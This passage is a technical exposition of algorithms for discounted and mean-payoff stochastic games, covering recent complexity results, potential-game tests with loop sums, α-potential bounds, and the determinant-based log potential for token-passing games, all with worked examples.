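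The choice of rule therefore matters, and its effect differs between one player and two. Dantzig's rule switches only the action with the largest gain. According to the survey of earlier results in Zhong and Ye's *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), if every action leads to one certain next state, this rule solves one-player problems in strongly polynomial time for every discount factor, whereas Howard's method can take exponentially many rounds on them. *Simple Strategy-Iteration with Dantzig's Rule is not Strongly Polynomial* (2026) proves that the corresponding method for two opposed players is not strongly polynomial, even without random transitions.

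Choosing switches at random avoids the worst of this. The Random-Action-Removal algorithm starts from any policy of player 1, deletes a random action that the policy doesn't use, and solves the smaller game by the same method. If the deleted action doesn't improve on the result, the whole game is solved. Otherwise player 1 switches to that action and the algorithm starts again on the full game from the better policy. *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm* (Zwick, 2026) shows that this takes e^{O(√(n ln(m/n)))} steps on average, where n and m count only player 1's states and actions. With two actions in each state, the bound is e^{2√n} for any discount factor. For 100 states that is about 485 million steps, compared with about 10³⁰ policies.

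### What the 2026 results settle

Zwick's July 2026 paper called it a major open problem whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for turn-based games with two opposed players when γ is part of the input. Several papers from later in the year repeat that statement, but the question now has an answer. In early October OpenAI published manuscripts that *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists as giving quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. Players in a mean-payoff game care about the average reward per step rather than a discounted total. Parity games have no random transitions, and computer scientists use them to check whether software meets its specification.

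OpenAI's algorithm finds the states from which player 1 can secure an average of at least zero. For an input of L binary digits, it takes 2^{O((log L)²)} steps, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026, *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*). The same paper cites Andersson and Miltersen's proof that mean-payoff and discounted turn-based games are equally hard up to a polynomial factor, so the result also covers discounted games with γ as part of the input. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (2026) also applies to discounted games, using a different method that approximates the fixed point of any operation that, like T, shrinks the largest difference between two lists.

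*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports that by the end of November there was a polynomial-time algorithm for two opposed players in turn-based games with random transitions. Polynomial time allows the number of operations to grow with the number of digits in the input, but strongly polynomial time does not. Lu and colleagues have a strongly polynomial algorithm for games in which the number k of states with random transitions is fixed. Their bound is N^{O(2^k)} operations, where N is roughly the number of states and actions, so the algorithm is useful only for very small k. When k = 0, they solve discounted games in strongly polynomial time for every discount factor γ.

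Their method for k = 0 is also a form of improvement, but it changes both players' policies in every round. Player 1's policy guarantees a lower bound on the values, and player 2's policy guarantees an upper bound. The method uses an auxiliary calculation around the midpoint of the bounds to find candidate actions, and each player adopts a candidate only where it improves that player's own guarantee. Every round at least halves the largest distance between the bounds, whatever the discount factor. Strategy iteration guarantees only a reduction by a factor of γ per round, so at γ = 0.999 it may need 693 rounds to achieve the same reduction.

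The optimal values of a one-player discounted decision process are the smallest numbers V(s) that satisfy V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a)V(s′) for every state and action, so finding them is a linear program. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that earlier algorithms for linear programming took a number of operations that grew with the number of digits in the input. OpenAI's algorithm of 24 November removed that dependence. One-player problems can therefore be solved in strongly polynomial time for every discount factor, even though Howard's method can take exponentially long on them.

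On the same day, OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, so no simplex method that moves from corner to corner can be fast on all linear programs. This result is not evidence against policy iteration, which corresponds to the simplex method on decision processes, because a short sequence of improving steps always exists there, as shown above.

Zhong and Ye study robust decision processes, in which one player plans against the worst case within given limits on rewards and transition probabilities. The worst case acts as an opposing second player, and turn-based games are a special case. For a fixed γ, they build a single linear program of polynomial size whose solutions give the optimal policies. They prove strongly polynomial bounds only for particular kinds of uncertainty, and note that covering the whole class would require a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming.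 Such an algorithm appeared a month later, and combining it with their construction gives a strongly polynomial bound for the whole class when γ is fixed.

These algorithms affect what proofs can assume more than how programs should work. At γ = 0.9 or 0.99, strategy iteration is easy to write and normally finishes quickly. When γ is extremely close to 1, a program should limit the number of rounds and, if it hits the limit, report the guarantee it has reached.

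In a discounted game, players can get optimal policies directly from exact values by picking the best look-ahead action in every state. *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (2026) shows that with average rewards, getting optimal policies from exact values is as hard as solving the game.

### Both players choosing in the same state

If both opposed players choose in the same state, the current values define a one-shot game in each state with payoffs r(s, a, b) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a, b)V(s′). T replaces each state's value with the value of its one-shot game. T still shrinks distances by a factor of γ, so applying it repeatedly converges to V*, but slowly when γ is near 1. Naive policy iteration is meant to be faster. It solves the one-shot game in every state, uses both players' optimal strategies as their new policies, computes the values of those policies exactly,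 and repeats.

This loop can occur even in a game with one state. Let γ = 3/4, and let player 1 choose the row and player 2 the column.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, game continues | 6, game continues with probability 1/3 |
| Bottom | 2, game continues | 1, game continues |

The entries are payments to player 1, and nothing more is paid once the game ends. When the current value is 4, the one-shot payoffs are 6 and 7 in the top row and 5 and 4 in the bottom row. The solution is top and left, which is worth 12 if played at every step, so the next value is 12. The payoffs then become 12 and 9 in the top row and 11 and 10 in the bottom row. The solution is now bottom and right, which is worth 4 if played at every step, so the value returns to 4. The method keeps alternating between 4 and 12 and never reaches the true value of 8, which the players get by playing top and right.

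Strategy iteration avoids the loop. When player 1 plays top, player 2's full best response is to play right, which gives 8 immediately. When the players choose simultaneously, the optimal policies may require mixing, so strategy iteration may approach them without reaching them. Each round also requires solving a complete one-player problem.

The Filar–Tolwinski method keeps the rounds that take little computation and uses the new values as a direction in which to move. It measures the residual, which is the distance between V and TV, and shortens the move if the full one doesn't reduce the residual enough. In the example, moving from 4 to 12 leaves the residual at 2, while half the move gives exactly 8. The original paper offered a proof that the method always finds the solution, but Badger, Huang and Petrik (2026) found that the proof is wrong and that the method can loop indefinitely,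 even in small games. Their repair, Residual Conditioned Policy Iteration, builds on the same method and is guaranteed to converge. In their numerical tests, it was several orders of magnitude faster than other methods with such a guarantee.

Adding a simple test to the naive method makes it safe. After each round, the program accepts the new values only if their residual is at most γ times the old one. Otherwise it replaces V with TV, which always passes the test. The residual then shrinks by at least a factor of γ in every round, and no entry of V is further from V* than the residual divided by 1 − γ. In the example, the program rejects the jump from 4 to 12 and moves to 6 instead. It then reaches 8 within two more rounds, however it breaks the tie between left and right.

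## Testing whether a game has an additive potential

With one player or two opposed players, a single set of values can measure progress. When several players have different interests, one player's improvement can lower the others' values, so proving that improvement ends requires a separate function to measure progress. The simplest is an additive potential, the exact potential that defines a Markov potential game.

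### The exact definition

Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, call a game a Markov potential game if every starting state s has a function Φ_s of the joint policy such that

Φ_s(π′_i, π_−i) − Φ_s(π_i, π_−i) = V_i(s; π′_i, π_−i) − V_i(s; π_i, π_−i)

for every player i, all policies π_i and π′_i, and all policies π_−i of the others. The policies are stationary and may randomise. Averaging Φ_s over starting states gives a potential for a random start.

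The equation means that V_i − Φ_s stays the same when player i changes policy. Each player's value is therefore the sum of Φ_s, which all players share, and a term that depends only on the other players' policies, which Leonardos and colleagues call the dummy term. With two players, Φ_s cancels in V_1 − V_2, so this difference must be a function of player 1's policy plus a function of player 2's policy.

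If all players receive the same rewards, they all have the same value, and that value is a potential with zero dummy terms. It remains a potential if one player receives an extra fixed reward at every step, because the extra reward adds the same constant to that player's value under every policy.

Each starting state has its own potential. A player who changes actions in several states may gain when play starts in state 1 but lose when it starts in state 2, in which case Φ_1 rises and Φ_2 falls. A termination proof must therefore evaluate every step from the same starting state, or the same distribution over starting states, and does not cover a program that changes the start between steps.

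### Adding up the gains around a loop

One test has players 1 and 2 each switch between two policies while all other players' policies stay fixed. Player 1 switches to the second policy, player 2 does the same, player 1 switches back, and player 2 switches back. In a Markov potential game, each switching player's gain (negative for a loss) equals the change in Φ_s. Φ_s ends where it began, so the four gains sum to zero. One loop with a non-zero sum proves that the game has no additive potential.

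The keep-or-send game fails this test. Starting in state 1 with both players sending, player 1 gains 4 by switching to keep. Player 2 then gains nothing by switching to keep, because the game never leaves state 1. Player 1 gains 5 by switching back to send, and player 2 then gains 0.86 by doing the same. The four gains sum to 9.86, but an additive potential would require them to sum to zero.

*On Characterizations of Potential and Ordinal Potential Games* (2024) restates Monderer and Shapley's theorem that a one-shot game has an exact potential if and only if every such four-step loop sums to zero. We don't need to check longer loops separately. The theorem applies to a Markov game if we treat each whole policy as a single strategy, and *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) includes this version of the test.

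For two players the calculation is shorter. Let D be V_1 − V_2. The loop sum equals

D(π′_1, π_2) + D(π_1, π′_2) − D(π_1, π_2) − D(π′_1, π′_2),

so a program needs only the value of one reward, r_1 − r_2, under four joint policies.

### Why a potential in every state is not enough

A game can lack an additive potential even if the immediate rewards in each state form a one-shot potential game, because immediate rewards leave out where the game goes next. Every state of a turn-based game meets this condition, since only one player chooses there and that player's reward is a potential. The keep-or-send game meets it in both states but has no additive potential.

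Leonardos and colleagues show that this can happen even when the players broadly want the same thing. In their example, players A and B each choose 0 or 1 in state 0. State 1 gives no reward, and the game never leaves it.

| State 0 | B plays 0 | B plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A plays 0 | 5 to A, 2 to B, game stays in state 0 | −1 to A, −2 to B, game moves to state 1 |
| A plays 1 | −5 to A, −4 to B, game moves to state 1 | 1 to A, 4 to B, game moves to state 1 |

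The immediate rewards have an exact potential φ, equal to 4 and 0 in the top row and −6 and 2 in the bottom row. The top-left choice repeats forever, so with γ = 0.9 it is worth 50 to A and 20 to B. If play starts in the state with these rewards, the switching players' gains around the loop are −55, 8, −2 and 22. They add up to −27, but an exact potential requires a sum of zero. For a general discount factor the sum is −3γ/(1 − γ). If play starts in state 1, every value is zero and a constant serves as a potential, so whether this game has a potential depends on the starting state.

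Let p and q be the probabilities that A and B play 0. Each player's value from state 0 is the expected immediate reward divided by 1 − γpq. The dummy term in A's reward depends only on B's action, but A's policy affects how many times A collects it, so it affects A's own incentives. Because the term differs between the players, it can't go into a common potential.

Improvement still ends in this game. A's value rises with p exactly when q is above 1/6, and B's value rises with q exactly when p is above 2/3. The function φ rises with p and q under the same conditions, so it is an ordinal potential for the whole game. A non-zero loop sum rules out an additive potential but doesn't imply that improvement cycles. Some games that fail the test have a potential for the logarithms of the values, which the next section covers.

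Another example from the same paper has no potential of any kind. Player A receives 2 at every step in state 0 and nothing in state 1, while player B receives nothing in state 0 and 2 in state 1. The actions don't affect the immediate rewards, so each state is trivially a potential game. The state changes whenever the two actions differ. Suppose play starts in state 0, γ = 0.9, and both players always play 0 in state 1, which keeps the game there. If their actions in state 0 match, A's value is 20 and B's is 0. If they differ, A's value is 2 and B's is 18. B gains 18 by breaking a match, and A then gains 18 by restoring it. Doing this twice returns both players to their original actions, so the four changes form a loop in which every step is an improvement for the player who makes it and the gains sum to 72.

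Testing states separately can also reject a game that does have a potential. In an example from Leonardos and colleagues, two players play matching pennies in one state, where one wins 1 and the other loses 1. In the next state they have no choice of action, and each receives the other's previous reward divided by γ. Matching pennies has no potential, but after discounting, each player's rewards from the two states cancel whatever the players do. If the rest of the game is a potential game and the players can't influence when they return to matching pennies, the whole game is a Markov potential game.

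### Conditions that restore the potential

Suppose every state is a potential game and the players' actions do not affect the transitions. Then no player can change how often the game visits each state, so the discounted total of player i's dummy terms does not depend on player i's policy. Leonardos and colleagues show that the discounted total of the state potentials is then a potential for the whole game.

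The paper also gives a condition for games in which actions do affect transitions. It requires each player's dummy term to be the same function of the others' actions in every state. This isn't sufficient, because the others' actions may depend on the state, which each player can influence. Suppose player 1 chooses whether the next state is A or B, and receives 1 whenever player 2 plays "pay". Player 2 always receives nothing. The state potentials are zero and the dummy terms are the same in both states. With γ = 0.9 and a start in A, player 1's values when player 2 pays only in A and when player 2 pays only in B are as follows.

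| | Player 2 pays only in A | Player 2 pays only in B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 always chooses A | 10 | 0 |
| Player 1 always chooses B | 1 | 9 |

Player 2's gains are always zero, so the loop sum is −9 − 9 = −18. The condition does work if each player's dummy term is constant, but then the players' rewards differ only by constants. Leonardos and colleagues use the condition to argue that the congestion game in their experiments is a Markov potential game, but that argument doesn't hold either.

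A more useful case is separate state chains, where each player has a local state that only that player's actions affect. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) assumes that when a player changes both local state and action, that player's reward changes by the same amount as a common function φ. With separate chains, this makes the whole game a Markov potential game, provided players choose their actions without seeing each other's local states. If they can see them, the example above is a counterexample, with A and B as player 1's local states. Hiding A and B from player 2 in that example means player 1's choices don't affect either player's value, so the potential exists.

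*Decentralized Learning for Stochastic Games* (Sayin, 2023) describes a network in which each player has a separate chain and produces a payoff that depends on their own state and action and their neighbours' actions. Each player's reward is their own payoff plus their neighbours' payoffs. If players see only their own states, the discounted total of all payoffs in the network is a potential, because a player's deviation changes only payoffs included in that player's reward.

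Outside these cases, additive potentials are rare. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) calls the assumption rigid when rewards differ, because it strongly restricts the transitions. *Markov Population Potential Game* (2026), which models traffic as flows of many travellers, requires the expected marginal effect of each flow on the transitions to be zero. The paper also describes one of its conditions as difficult to verify, because the values involved depend recursively on rewards and transitions.

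### How many loops to check

Suppose two players both choose between two actions in each of 10 states. Each player has 1,024 pure policies, and so 523,776 pairs of policies, which makes about 270 billion loops. Most of them don't need to be checked. If we fix one reference policy per player and every loop through both reference policies sums to zero, then D splits into the two required parts, so all other loops sum to zero too. That leaves 1,023² loops to check, or about a million. With 20 states, it leaves about 1.1 trillion. The number grows further with more players, since the test must cover every pair of players and every combination of policies for the rest.

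Checking every pure policy does not prove that a game meets the definition, because values are not linear in randomised policies. Suppose γ is 0.9 and player 2 never receives anything. If both players play 0, player 1 receives 1 and the game continues. If player 1 plays 0 and player 2 plays 1, player 1 receives 10 and the game ends. If player 1 plays 1, the game ends without a payment. Whatever player 2 does, playing 0 is worth 10 to player 1 and playing 1 is worth 0, so all pure loops sum to zero. But an even mixture is worth 0.91 to player 1 if player 2 plays 0, and 5 if player 2 plays 1. The loop in which player 1 switches between 0 and the even mixture, and player 2 switches between 0 and 1, therefore has sum −9.09 + 5 = −4.09. A potential on pure policies is still enough to prove that improvement among pure policies ends.

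Testing random policies avoids most of this work. Each value is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so each loop sum is too, and such a ratio is either zero everywhere or non-zero at almost every point. A program can therefore draw a fully randomised policy for each player, plus a second one for each of the two players under test, and compute one loop sum. A non-zero sum proves that there is no additive potential. In exact arithmetic, if the sum is zero for every pair of players, then an additive potential exists with probability one. Ten players need 45 loops, and each linear solve gives the values for all starting states. Ordinary computer arithmetic can't distinguish a very small sum from zero, so it is worth repeating the test with several draws, including nearly pure policies.

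### Games that nearly pass

Guo and colleagues measure how far a game is from having an additive potential. For any function Φ(s, π), they take the largest difference between a player's gain from a deviation and the resulting change in Φ, over all players, starting states and policies. The smallest such value over all Φ is α, and the game is called a Markov α-potential game. If α is 0, it is a Markov potential game.

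Every finite Markov game is a Markov α-potential game for some α, since with Φ = 0 the largest difference is the largest gain or loss from a deviation, which is finite. The name is therefore informative only through the size of α. Guo and colleagues also prove that some Φ achieves the minimum α. They restrict the search to a set of bounded functions that vary with the policy in a uniformly controlled way, and the largest difference is continuous on that set.

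Loop sums give a lower bound on α. Φ returns to its starting value after four steps, and each gain differs from the change in Φ by at most α, so α is at least a quarter of the absolute value of the loop sum. This gives α ≥ 6.75 for the example with shared aims and α ≥ 18 for the example with opposed interests. No deviation in the second game changes a value by more than 18, so the constant function Φ = 0 achieves the bound and the smallest possible α is 18.

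If α is small, a maximiser of Φ is nearly an equilibrium. Suppose π* comes within ε of the maximum of Φ from every starting state. A deviation by player i then raises Φ by at most ε, so it raises player i's value by at most α + ε, and π* is an (α + ε)-Nash equilibrium. The argument works for any function with a known bound on the difference, even if a better one exists. In the opposed game, it shows only that every joint policy is an 18-Nash equilibrium, which is uninformative because 18 is not small compared with the gains available in the game.

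By the same inequality, if players change policy only when they gain more than α + δ, each step raises Φ by more than δ, so the process ends at an (α + δ)-Nash equilibrium. Steps with smaller gains may lower Φ and can form a cycle.

### Computing a bound on α

To compute a bound, Guo and colleagues consider only functions Φ that are the discounted total of a common reward φ(s, a). Let W_i be the discounted total of φ − r_i. They minimise a number y subject to

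|W_i(s; π′_i, π_−i) − W_i(s; π_i, π_−i)| ≤ y

for every player, starting state and choice of policies, along with a limit on the size of φ. This is a semi-infinite linear programme. It has finitely many unknowns, namely y and one number φ(s, a) for each state and joint action, but infinitely many linear constraints, because there are infinitely many policies. The optimal y is an upper bound on α, since a function outside this family might do better.

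Guo and colleagues use a stochastic gradient method that handles the constraints gradually and converges to a solution with probability 1. If it stops early, some constraints may still fail, so the y it has reached is an estimate, not a proven bound. Checking the constraints requires a search only over the other players' policies. Once those are fixed, the worst pair π_i and π′_i are the policies that maximise and minimise W_i, and finding each is a one-player problem.

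Once φ is known, a maximiser can also be found by solving a one-player problem, where a single decision-maker chooses every player's action to maximise the total of φ. The solution is pure and optimal from every starting state. This method is practical only for a few players, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players.

Guo and colleagues give formulas for two classes of games. In one, the perturbed team game, each player's reward is a shared reward plus a private term of size at most κ, and their bound is α ≤ 2κ/(1 − γ)². A shorter argument gives a tighter bound. If Φ is the discounted total of the shared reward, then V_i − Φ is the discounted total of the private terms, which lies between −κ/(1 − γ) and κ/(1 − γ). A deviation can change this difference by at most 2κ/(1 − γ), so α ≤ 2κ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.1, the bound falls from 2,000 to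 20. This may partly explain why α grew much more slowly with γ in their numerical example than their bound does.

The improved bound is nearly tight. The game with opposed interests is a perturbed team game with a shared reward of 1 and κ = 1. At γ = 0.9, the bound is 20 and the true α is 18. Any game can be written as a perturbed team game by setting the shared reward halfway between the highest and lowest rewards that the players receive for each state and joint action. So in any game, α is at most the largest difference between two players' rewards for the same state and joint action, divided by 1 − γ.

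The other class is Markov congestion games, in which players choose among a set E of resources and the usage of each resource affects the next state. Each of N players contributes 1/N to the usage. If a change in usage changes each transition probability by at most ζ times the total change, then

α ≤ 2ζγ|S||E|Ψ_max / (N(1 − γ)),

where |S| is the number of states and Ψ_max is the largest discounted total of Rosenthal's potential. A single player among many barely affects the transitions, so the game resembles one in which actions don't affect them at all.

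The bound is weaker than it seems, because rewards in this model are also proportional to 1/N. Suppose each player uses one resource, and its reward before division by N is between 0 and 1. Then no value exceeds 1/(N(1 − γ)), so choosing Φ = 0 already bounds α by that amount. If Ψ_max is near its ceiling of 1/(1 − γ), the formula gives a smaller bound only when ζ is below (1 − γ)/(2γ|S||E|), which is about 0.007 with γ = 0.9, two states and four resources. Adding players does not help, because both bounds shrink at the same rate. The formula gives a worse bound under a threshold rule, such as the one in the experiments of Guo and colleagues, where a resource becomes congested once more than half of the players use it. A single player can then decide the next state, so ζ is at least N/2 and the formula no longer shrinks as N grows.

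### Near-potential games

The idea of α comes from one-shot games. In *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*, Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011) define the distance between two games as the largest difference between what a player gains from a deviation in one game and from the same deviation in the other. They find the closest potential game by convex optimisation, with finitely many constraints because a one-shot game has finitely many pure choices. The table shows one of their examples, with the payoffs of the closest potential game in brackets.

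| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 8, 2 (7, 3) | 8, 8 (9, 7) |
| Row plays B | 2, 2 (3, 1) | 12, 10 (11, 11) |

Starting from (A, A), the gains around the loop are −6, 8, −4 and −6, which sum to −8. Adding 2 to each gain spreads the correction evenly over the four steps and gives the closest potential game, with gains of −4, 10, −2 and −4. The distance is 2, a quarter of the absolute value of the loop sum.

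Candogan and colleagues prove that if a game with h pure joint choices is at distance δ from a potential game, better responses eventually stay among δh-Nash equilibria. Around a loop of m improving steps, the potential returns to its starting value, so the gains add up to at most mδ, and m is at most h. In the example, δh = 2 × 4 = 8, although better responses reach the exact equilibrium where both play B. The guarantee is weak for Markov games because, if we treat pure policies as strategies, h is the number of pure joint policies, which grows exponentially with the number of states. The factor h disappears if players switch only for gains larger than δ.

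Better responses can cycle in a game that is very close to one where they reach an equilibrium. Candogan and colleagues give two 2 × 2 games that differ in one payoff, which is θ in one and −θ in the other. For small positive θ, better responses reach an equilibrium in the first game and cycle forever through all four action pairs in the second. Both games have a loop sum of about 4, so each is at distance about 1 from the nearest potential game, however small θ is.

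Maheshwari, Sastry and Wu (2024), in *Decentralized Learning in General-sum Markov Games*, refine the Markov version. They require a player's gain and the change in Φ to differ by at most κ times the distance between the player's old and new policies, so the error must be small when the policy change is small. (Their κ is unrelated to the one for perturbed team games.) The distance is the square root of the summed squared changes in action probabilities, which is at most √(2|S|). The game's α is therefore at most κ√(2|S|), and a maximiser of Φ is an equilibrium to within the same bound.

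The refinement matters when players adjust their policies gradually. Suppose a player moves by a distance of 0.01 and gains 0.01. If we know only that α = 0.1, Φ may have fallen, and may fall again at every later step. If κ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.001, so Φ rose by at least 0.009. The convergence proof by Maheshwari and colleagues relies on the bound given by κ, and the fixed error allowed by α would not be enough.

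## Games with a product or logarithm potential

An additive potential has to match the size of every player's gain, which few games with differing rewards allow. A function can instead match gains in proportion, rising by 10% whenever a player raises its own value by 10%. The logarithm of such a function, called a log potential, is an exact potential for the logarithms of the values, because logarithms turn ratios into differences.

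Jin and colleagues found such a potential for turn-based games with localised rewards, in which each player controls one state and receives rewards only there. All rewards must also have the same sign, and the argument is simplest when they are positive. The game is like passing a token, where only the holder acts and receives a reward. The holder's action determines both the reward and the probability that each player holds the token next. When rewards are positive, each player wants a high reward and an early return of the token, and these aims can conflict.

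The smallest example has two players and γ = 1/2. The player holding the token can pass, which gives a reward of 1 and moves the token to the other player, or stay, which gives a reward of 0.6 and keeps it. A player who always stays receives 0.6 at every step, for a total discounted reward of 0.6/(1 − 1/2) = 1.2. A player who passes to someone who always stays receives 1 once and nothing afterward. If both always pass, each receives 1 at every second step, for a total discounted reward of 1/(1 − 1/4) ≈ 1.333.

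### The determinant formula

Let state i be the state that player i controls. Let r_i be player i's expected reward in state i under the current policy, and let V_i be player i's value when play starts there. Player i's values across all states solve a linear system with matrix I − γP and a right-hand side that has r_i in row i and zeros elsewhere.

Cramer's rule gives any single entry of the solution as a ratio of two determinants. The denominator is D = det(I − γP). The numerator is the determinant of the same matrix after the right-hand side has replaced column i. That column now has only one non-zero entry, so the numerator is r_i times E_i, where E_i is the determinant of I − γP without row i and column i. Therefore

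V_i = r_i E_i / D.

Attia and Oliu-Barton (2018), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, apply the same rule to two-player zero-sum games. They keep the whole reward vector in the replaced column because a player in these games can earn rewards in every state.

Player i's policy affects only row i of the matrix. E_i doesn't contain that row, so it depends only on the other players' policies. D contains every row, but it is the same for all players. The formula thus splits each value into the player's own part (r_i), a part that depends only on the others (E_i) and a part common to all players (1/D).

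Both determinants are positive. When the discount factor is 0, the matrix is the identity, whose determinant is 1. As the discount factor grows to γ, the matrix stays invertible, as shown earlier, so its determinant changes continuously without reaching zero and remains positive. The same argument applies to the smaller matrix used for E_i.

In the example, suppose player 1 stays and player 2 passes. Then I − γP has rows (1/2, 0) and (−1/2, 1), so D = 1/2, E_1 = 1 and E_2 = 1/2. The formula gives V_1 = 0.6 × 1/(1/2) = 1.2 and V_2 = 1 × (1/2)/(1/2) = 1, as before.

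When every action leads to one certain next state, each joint policy moves the token around one or more cycles. D is then the product of 1 − γ^L over these cycles, where L is the length of the cycle. States outside the cycles do not affect D. If both players stay, there are two cycles of length 1 and D = 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25. If both pass, there is one cycle of length 2 and D = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

### The log potential and its proof

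The potential of Jin and colleagues is

Φ = log(r_1 r_2 ⋯ r_n / D),

with natural logarithms. Suppose player i changes policy, and mark the new quantities with a dash. The other players' rewards stay the same, so Φ changes by log(r′_i/r_i) − log(D′/D). The player's own value changes by the same proportion as r_i/D, because E_i stays the same. So

Φ′ − Φ = log V′_i − log V_i.

The identity holds for every player and for both randomised and pure policies. In the terms used for additive potentials, log V_i is Φ plus a dummy term that player i cannot influence. The dummy term is log E_i minus the logarithms of the other players' rewards.

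The same function Φ works for every starting state, whereas an additive potential can differ between starting states. If play begins in another state, player i's value is V_i times the average discount accumulated before the token first reaches state i. Player i doesn't act before then, so this factor doesn't depend on player i's policy. A policy change that raises player i's value from state i by 10% therefore raises it by 10% from every starting state that can reach state i.

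With finitely many pure policies, improvement steps must therefore end at a pure equilibrium. Jin and colleagues first prove that a pure equilibrium exists without using Φ. An improving switch by player i requires r′_i/D′ > r_i/D. If improving switches formed a loop, every player would end with the policy they started with, so multiplying all these inequalities would cancel the reward ratios and give the contradiction D > D.

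The highest Φ occurs at a pure joint policy. A determinant is linear in each of its rows, and each player sets one row, so the D of a randomised joint policy is the average of D over the pure joint policies that the players might draw. The product of the rewards is the same kind of average, because the players draw independently. A ratio of two such averages cannot exceed the largest of the individual ratios, so no randomised joint policy has a higher Φ than the best pure one. The best pure joint policy is therefore an equilibrium even when players can deviate to randomised policies.

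At any joint policy, the gradient of log V_i with respect to player i's own action probabilities equals the gradient of Φ with respect to those probabilities. Φ therefore also increases when all players simultaneously take small enough gradient steps to raise their own log values. Jin and colleagues suggest studying such independent learning in these games but do not analyse it.

A program can use the identity to catch mistakes by checking, after each accepted switch, that the change in Φ equals the change in the logarithm of the mover's value, up to rounding. It is best to compute log D directly, by adding the logarithms of the absolute values of the pivots in the linear solve, because D itself can be too small for ordinary floating-point numbers. With γ = 0.99 and 200 players who all keep the token, D is 0.01²⁰⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero.

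### Zero and negative rewards

If even one player earns nothing, the product of rewards is zero and Φ is minus infinity, so an improvement by any other player does not change Φ. The reward floor that Jin and colleagues use, described earlier, avoids this.

A proof of exact termination does not need to change the rewards. An improving player ends up with a positive reward, because the new value exceeds an old value that was at least zero, so the number of players with zero reward never rises. It falls whenever a player leaves a zero reward, which can happen at most n times. While it stays the same, each mover already had a positive reward, so the sum of log r_j over the players with positive rewards, minus log D, rises by the mover's log gain.

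Adding a constant to make rewards positive doesn't work if the constant is added only at the player's own state. A player who loses 1 each time the token visits wants it to stay away. Adding 2 turns the loss into a gain of 1, so the player now wants the token back as soon as possible.

When all rewards are zero or below, Jin and colleagues work with the losses ℓ_i = −r_i. Player i's loss is then ℓ_i E_i/D, and Φ = log(ℓ_1 ℓ_2 ⋯ ℓ_n/D) changes by exactly the change in the logarithm of the mover's loss. An improvement makes that loss smaller, so Φ falls and −Φ is the potential. Jin and colleagues write that Φ increases at each step here too, which is a sign error. Their conclusion still holds, because Φ falls by a minimum amount at every step and has a lower limit, so the procedure must stop.

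The printed pseudocode for this case needs a correction. Each round begins by copying the old joint policy over the new one, which discards the switch found in the previous round, so the program would never finish. The version for non-negative rewards copies in the right direction.

When all rewards are zero or negative, a player with a zero-reward action can take it and get a value of 0, the best possible, whatever the others do. Once all such players have done so, the remaining players have strictly negative rewards, and Φ is finite if the product includes only those players.

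The argument requires all rewards to have the same sign, because a player with positive rewards gains when D falls and the token returns more often, while a player with negative rewards gains when D rises. With rewards of both signs, a pure equilibrium may not exist.

### Where the potential is highest

The table gives all four pure joint policies of the stay-or-pass game.

| Joint policy | Value to player 1 | Value to player 2 | D | Φ |
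|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.365 |
| Player 1 stays, player 2 passes | 1.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.182 |
| Player 1 passes, player 2 stays | 1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.182 |
| Both pass | 1.333 | 1.333 | 0.75 | 0.288 |

Suppose player 1 stays and player 2 passes. If player 2 switches to staying, its value rises from 1 to 1.2, and Φ rises by log(1.2/1) = 0.182, from 0.182 to 0.365. If player 1 switches to passing instead, its value rises from 1.2 to 1.333, and Φ rises by log(1.333/1.2) = 0.105, from 0.182 to 0.288. Both paths end after one step, since neither player can gain by switching from "both stay" or "both pass".

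The game therefore has two pure equilibria, and Φ is higher at the one that is worse for both players. A program that always makes the switch with the largest gain would choose player 2's switch (0.2) over player 1's (0.133) and finish at the worse equilibrium. Maximising Φ over all joint policies would also select that equilibrium.

This happens because Φ includes only the mover's gain. When player 1 starts to pass, player 2 gets the token back, which raises player 2's value from 1 to 1.333, but Φ leaves out that increase. Φ favours two short cycles over one long one. Both equilibria exist when the reward for staying is between 0.5 and 0.667. "Both pass" is better for both players throughout that range, but Φ is higher for "both stay" when the reward exceeds 0.577.

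If the payments are costs, so that staying costs 0.6 and passing costs 1, all the values in the table become negative but Φ does not change. The equilibria are then the two joint policies in which one player stays and the other passes. These have the lowest Φ, which follows from the sign change.

It is easy to mistake Φ for the logarithm of the product of the players' values. The two are related by

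log(V_1 V_2 ⋯ V_n) = Φ + log(E_1 E_2 ⋯ E_n) − (n − 1) log D.

In the stay-or-pass game, they agree at three of the four joint policies, so a quick check could miss the mistake. They differ when both players pass, where the product of the values is 1.778 and its logarithm is 0.575 instead of 0.288.

The product of the values can also fall when a player improves. If the reward for staying is 0.7 and both players pass, player 1 can raise its value from 1.333 to 1.4 by staying instead. This lowers player 2's value from 1.333 to 1 and the product of the values from 1.778 to 1.4, while Φ rises from 0.288 to 0.336, by the logarithm of 1.4/1.333. A termination proof that relies on the product of the values is therefore wrong, even though all the values are positive.

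### Plain gains and log gains around a loop

The stay-or-pass game treats both players alike. Consider the cycle that starts from "both stay", where player 1 switches to pass, then player 2 switches to pass, then player 1 returns to stay, and finally player 2 returns to stay. The plain gains around this cycle sum to zero. Halving player 2's rewards halves its values under every joint policy, so its preferences do not change, but the plain gains no longer sum to zero.

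| Step | Value before | Value after | Plain gain | Log gain |
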